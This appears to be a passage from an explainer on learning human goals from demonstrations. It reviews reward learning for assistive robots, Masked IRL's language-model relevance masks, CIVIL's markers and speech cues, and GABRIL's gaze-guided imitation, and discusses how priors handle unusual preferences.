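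Features made a large difference elsewhere. A successful scratch requires contact with the itch, enough movement since the last contact, and not too much force. The network's input contained all of this information, but the network didn't learn to combine it, even with more data or a larger network. Performance improved greatly when Tien and colleagues added a single variable for whether the robot had just scratched successfully. A pretrained model that recognised scratching might provide such a variable. In a separate comparison on the feeding task, the learned reward led to success 97.3% of the time when its input included information about the food, and 4.0% when it didn't. Without that information, the robot brought the spoon to the mouth but spilled the food on the way.

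Even a correct reward may not be enough to teach an agent the intended goal. *Exploring and Addressing Reward Confusion in Offline Preference Learning* (2024) cites the video game CoinRun, in which the coin is always on the right during training. Agents rewarded for getting the coin can learn to run to the right instead.

### What human writing could add

Tien and colleagues' networks had no pretraining, and so no prior knowledge that would favour feeding a patient over putting a spoon behind somebody's head. A language model has learned from many descriptions of people being fed, and from novels, advice columns and arguments in which people explain what they wanted and whether they went about it sensibly. This text seems to supply the kind of shared assumptions that behaviour alone can't provide.

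Andreas argued in *Language Models as Agent Models* (2022) that because people write for a purpose, a model can predict the next word better by inferring the writer's beliefs and goals from the text so far. He thought language models do this to some extent, though unreliably. But his argument is about writers, and a demonstrator who moves a cup leaves no text for a model to continue.

The theorem also applies to writing, because writing is behaviour. An anti-rational author who wanted readers to misunderstand might produce the same sentences as an honest one. Engineers who use a language model to infer goals therefore still make the normative assumption that people's written accounts of what they and others want are mostly right. This assumption is much more reasonable than many that IRL has relied on, but people's accounts differ. Armstrong and Mindermann cite a study in which Americans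 and Indians gave systematically different explanations of the same behaviour.

### Using a language model to mark what matters

Hwang, Forsey-Smerek and colleagues (2025), in *Masked IRL*, put a language model's knowledge to work in a more limited way. A robot arm carries a mug of coffee past a table, a laptop and a person. Nineteen numbers describe the scene, such as the position and rotation of the robot's hand and the position of the laptop. Each demonstration comes with an instruction, such as "Stay away from the laptop". Their method has four steps:

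1. If the instruction is ambiguous, GPT-5 compares the demonstration with the shortest path between the same two points and writes a clearer instruction that would explain the difference. "Stay away" might become "Stay away from the table".
2. GPT-4o receives the instruction and a description of the 19 variables, and marks each one as relevant (1) or irrelevant (0). These marks form a mask, $m$.
3. A reward network $r_\theta$ learns from the demonstrations, with a penalty if its output changes when an irrelevant variable does.
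4. The robot follows the path with the highest total reward.

The network in step 3 learns by maximum-entropy IRL, which assumes that the person chooses a path $\tau$ with a probability that rises exponentially with its total reward under the instruction $\ell$:

$$p(\tau \mid \ell) \propto e^{R_\theta(\tau \mid \ell)}$$

A path with one more unit of reward is about 2.7 times as likely. This formula contains a normative assumption, since it treats people as roughly rational with some random errors, and so excludes the anti-rational driver from the start. The penalty for using irrelevant variables is the average of

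$$\sum_{s}\ \sum_{j\,:\,m_j=0} \lvert \tilde r_{s,j} - r_s \rvert$$

where $r_s$ is the network's reward for a state $s$ along the path, and $\tilde r_{s,j}$ is its reward for the same state with random noise added to variable $j$. The second sum covers only the variables that the mask marks as irrelevant. If only the hand and the laptop matter, then shifting the person's position should leave the reward unchanged.

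An alternative to the penalty is to set the irrelevant variables to zero. This worked well when the researchers supplied correct masks but badly when GPT-4o supplied them, because the network could not use a variable that GPT-4o had wrongly excluded. With a penalty, the network can still use such a variable if the demonstrations strongly support doing so.

Hwang and colleagues compared their method, Masked IRL, with one that receives the same instructions but no masks. The method without masks needed up to 4.7 times as many demonstrations to do as well. Their main measure, though, is how often the learned reward picks the better of two paths, and Tien and colleagues' rewards also did very well on a measure of this kind. In tests based on 1,200 demonstrations with a real robot arm, Hwang and colleagues measured how much worse the learned reward's top-ranked path was than the best available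 path. This loss was 44.8% lower with GPT-4o's masks than without masks, and 59.4% lower with correct masks. But the learned reward only had to choose among existing test paths. Tien and colleagues' rewards failed when a policy was free to search for whatever scored highest, and nobody has tested Masked IRL that way.

GPT-4o's masks were imperfect even when the instruction was clear. In the next table, precision is the share of variables GPT-4o marked as relevant that were relevant, and recall is the share of relevant variables it marked.

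| Instruction | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| Ambiguous | 53.1% | 91.0% |
| Clarified by GPT-5 | 70.5% | 88.2% |
| Clear | 78.9% | 100% |

GPT-5's clarifications included the right instruction 76.4% of the time, well above chance. A random guess would be right a third of the time when the ambiguous instruction left out the object ("Stay close"), which could be the table, laptop or person, and half the time when it left out the relation ("Table").

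It is unclear how much of this success comes from knowing about people. Both methods received the same instructions, so the masks' benefit must come from GPT-4o's interpretation of them. But working out which variables describe a laptop takes knowledge of words more than knowledge of human wishes. Clarifying "Stay away" comes closer to inferring a goal, but the demonstration contains most of the answer because the path bends away from something. GPT-5 only has to assume that the person made the detour for a reason, and the researchers built this assumption into the prompt by asking it to explain the difference from the shortest path. They also told it which objects might matter, much as people wrote the questions about key events for Gemini in BPP. A harder test would leave out the instruction and the list of objects, and ask the model what the person was trying to do.

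### Asking the demonstrator for more

If the recordings leave the goal unclear, the demonstrator can add information to them. Dai and colleagues' robot couldn't tell whether to reach for the cup or the place beside the bowl, so they designed CIVIL to let people show the robot which one they meant. Before demonstrating, a person sticks small printed markers on the objects that matter, and a camera tracks their positions. While demonstrating, the person also mentions relevant objects aloud, and a pretrained vision model finds them in the images.

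Training has two phases. In the first, the software blacks out everything in the images except the marked or mentioned objects. An encoder $f$ learns features from these masked images $y'$, and a policy learns to act on the features. Some of the features must also match the markers' positions. The robot won't have masks or markers when it works alone, so in the second phase another encoder, $c$, learns to produce the same features from the full images $y$ and the robot's own state $x$. It minimises the sum of

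$$\lVert f(x, y') - c(x, y)\rVert^2$$

Dai and colleagues tested CIVIL on a real robot arm and deliberately added misleading cues to the demonstrations. In a cooking task, for example, a can of tomatoes always stood nearby when the robot had to stir vegetables, and a bottle of sauce when it had to scoop meat. During testing, they placed these objects at random. CIVIL did better than both alternatives in all four tasks. One alternative used the spoken instructions to adjust its image features. The other received the outlines of the relevant objects, but this information was not enough by itself. It still succeeded less than 15% of the time, partly because it had to find those outlines again while the robot was moving.

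They also compared CIVIL with a policy built on CLIP, a model trained to match images with captions. In simulation, CIVIL did significantly better on all three tasks, even though the researchers had adapted CLIP to each one. They left CLIP out of the experiments on the real arm because its features did so poorly in early tests. This suggests that general knowledge of images and words is a poor substitute for being told what matters, at least with so few demonstrations. But CIVIL had another advantage in two of the simulated tasks, where it also trained on extra scenes without actions, with objects in random places and their positions labelled. In one of these tasks, the demonstrations never placed the block in the centre of the table. After 120 demonstrations, CIVIL almost always picked it up from there, while the other methods did so less than 20% of the time. The extra scenes probably included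 blocks in the centre, so better coverage may explain part of the gap.

Adding markers and speech takes time that people could spend on more demonstrations. In a study with ten participants, each person taught the robot for five minutes with CIVIL and five minutes with ordinary cloning. They gave about 9 demonstrations with markers and speech, and about 11 without. Policies trained on seven minutes of the pooled data brought the cup to the coffee machine in over 77% of tests with CIVIL and about 40% with cloning. Some of this improvement may have little to do with causal confusion. The cup always started in the same place, yet the cloned policy failed to pick it up in 48% of tests, compared with 15% for CIVIL. The markers may have made the robot's movements more precise as well as directing it to the right object.

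### Where the demonstrator looks

People may forget to mention something, or not know what they are responding to. *GABRIL* (Banayeeanzade, Bahrani et al., 2025) used eye tracking to collect similar information without asking for it, recording where people looked while they played 15 Atari games and drove in CARLA. Each frame has a map $g$ that is bright where the person looked, has fainter, wider spots where they looked shortly before and after, and is dark elsewhere. The fainter spots are included because players remember what they have just seen and often look at things that are about to matter.

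The policy's image encoder produces its own map, $\phi$, of where its features are most active. Training adds the difference between the two maps to the ordinary cloning loss:

$$\mathcal L = \mathcal L_{\text{cloning}} + \lambda\,\lVert \phi - g \rVert^2$$

with the second term averaged over the frames and the points of the map. The eye tracker is only necessary during training.

The next table shows the average improvement over plain cloning, both in the ordinary games and in versions that show the previous action on the screen. OREO, which blanks out objects at random, uses no gaze data. GMD is an earlier method that uses gaze to decide which features to drop during training.

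| Method | Ordinary games | Previous action printed |
|---|---|---|
| OREO | 13.0% | 11.3% |
| GMD | 9.6% | 17.9% |
| GABRIL | 13.0% | 27.1% |
| GABRIL with OREO | 21.9% | 29.3% |
| GABRIL with GMD | 22.7% | 32.7% |

Without the printed action, GABRIL did no better than OREO. With it, GABRIL's improvement was more than twice as large, as one would expect if gaze helped the policy ignore the shortcut. Gaze didn't eliminate the shortcut's effect, though. Printing the previous action lowered plain cloning's score by about 30%, averaged over the games, and GABRIL's by about 22%. In CARLA, GABRIL improved the driving score by 8.2% on familiar routes and 8.5% in new weather and lighting.

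These gains come from the added information in the gaze data, since the plain clone learned from the same recordings without it. Banayeeanzade and colleagues don't report a control with gaze maps from the wrong frames, which would show how much the gains depend on exactly where the person looked. They also say their method isn't designed for copycat policies that exploit a history of frames. Gaze shows where in an image to look, but a policy can attend to the right car and still use it only to work out whether its own car was moving.

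Gaze and markers show what caused a person's action better than they show its goal. A marker on the cup shows that the cup matters, but not whether the person wants to fill it, wash it or keep it away from the laptop. A driver who looks at a pedestrian may be planning to stop or checking that there is no need to.

### Unusual demonstrators

A language model might fill in the goal by assuming that the person wants what most people want. Suppose it assigns a 95% probability to the person wanting the cup and 5% to the person wanting the place beside the bowl. Demonstrations in which the bowl always stands beside the cup can't change these probabilities. Even if the probabilities are accurate, the robot will always be wrong about the five people in 100 who want the place beside the bowl.

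One demonstration with the bowl somewhere else could correct this. Suppose people who want the place beside the bowl reach for it 99% of the time, and people who want the cup reach there by mistake 1% of the time. If the person reaches there, the probability that they want that place rises from 5% to 84%. But if the model had started at 0.1%, the probability would rise only to 9%, and the robot would still treat the person's choice as a mistake. A second such demonstration would raise it to 91%, if mistakes are independent.

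People's mistakes often aren't random. Somebody with a stiff wrist may put the cup down in an awkward place every time. Armstrong and Mindermann point out that methods that treat mistakes as random noise take a consistent error like this for a preference. A language model might avoid this by recognising the stiff wrist from the video, but it might also explain away an unusual preference as a physical limitation. Both explanations fit the same movements, so the choice between them depends on the prior.

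Masked IRL comes close to testing this. In its main simulations, Hwang and colleagues drew from 242 preferences, which cover every combination of wanting the mug near something, wanting it far away and not caring. Some are odd, such as wanting the coffee close to the laptop. In the test of ambiguous instructions, the word "Laptop" could come with a demonstration of either staying close to the laptop or staying away from it. If GPT-5 relied on what people usually want, it should have misread the instruction more often when the demonstration stayed close. Hwang and colleagues report only an average over all six preferences in that test, so we can't tell whether it did.

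Assumptions about what doesn't matter can mislead a robot in the same way. Dai and colleagues note that many methods alter the colours in training images to teach a robot to ignore colour, which is a problem if the person wants objects of a particular colour. With CIVIL, the person could mention the colour. Someone who wanted the robot to reach beside the bowl could put a marker there, and it wouldn't matter how few other people wanted the same thing.
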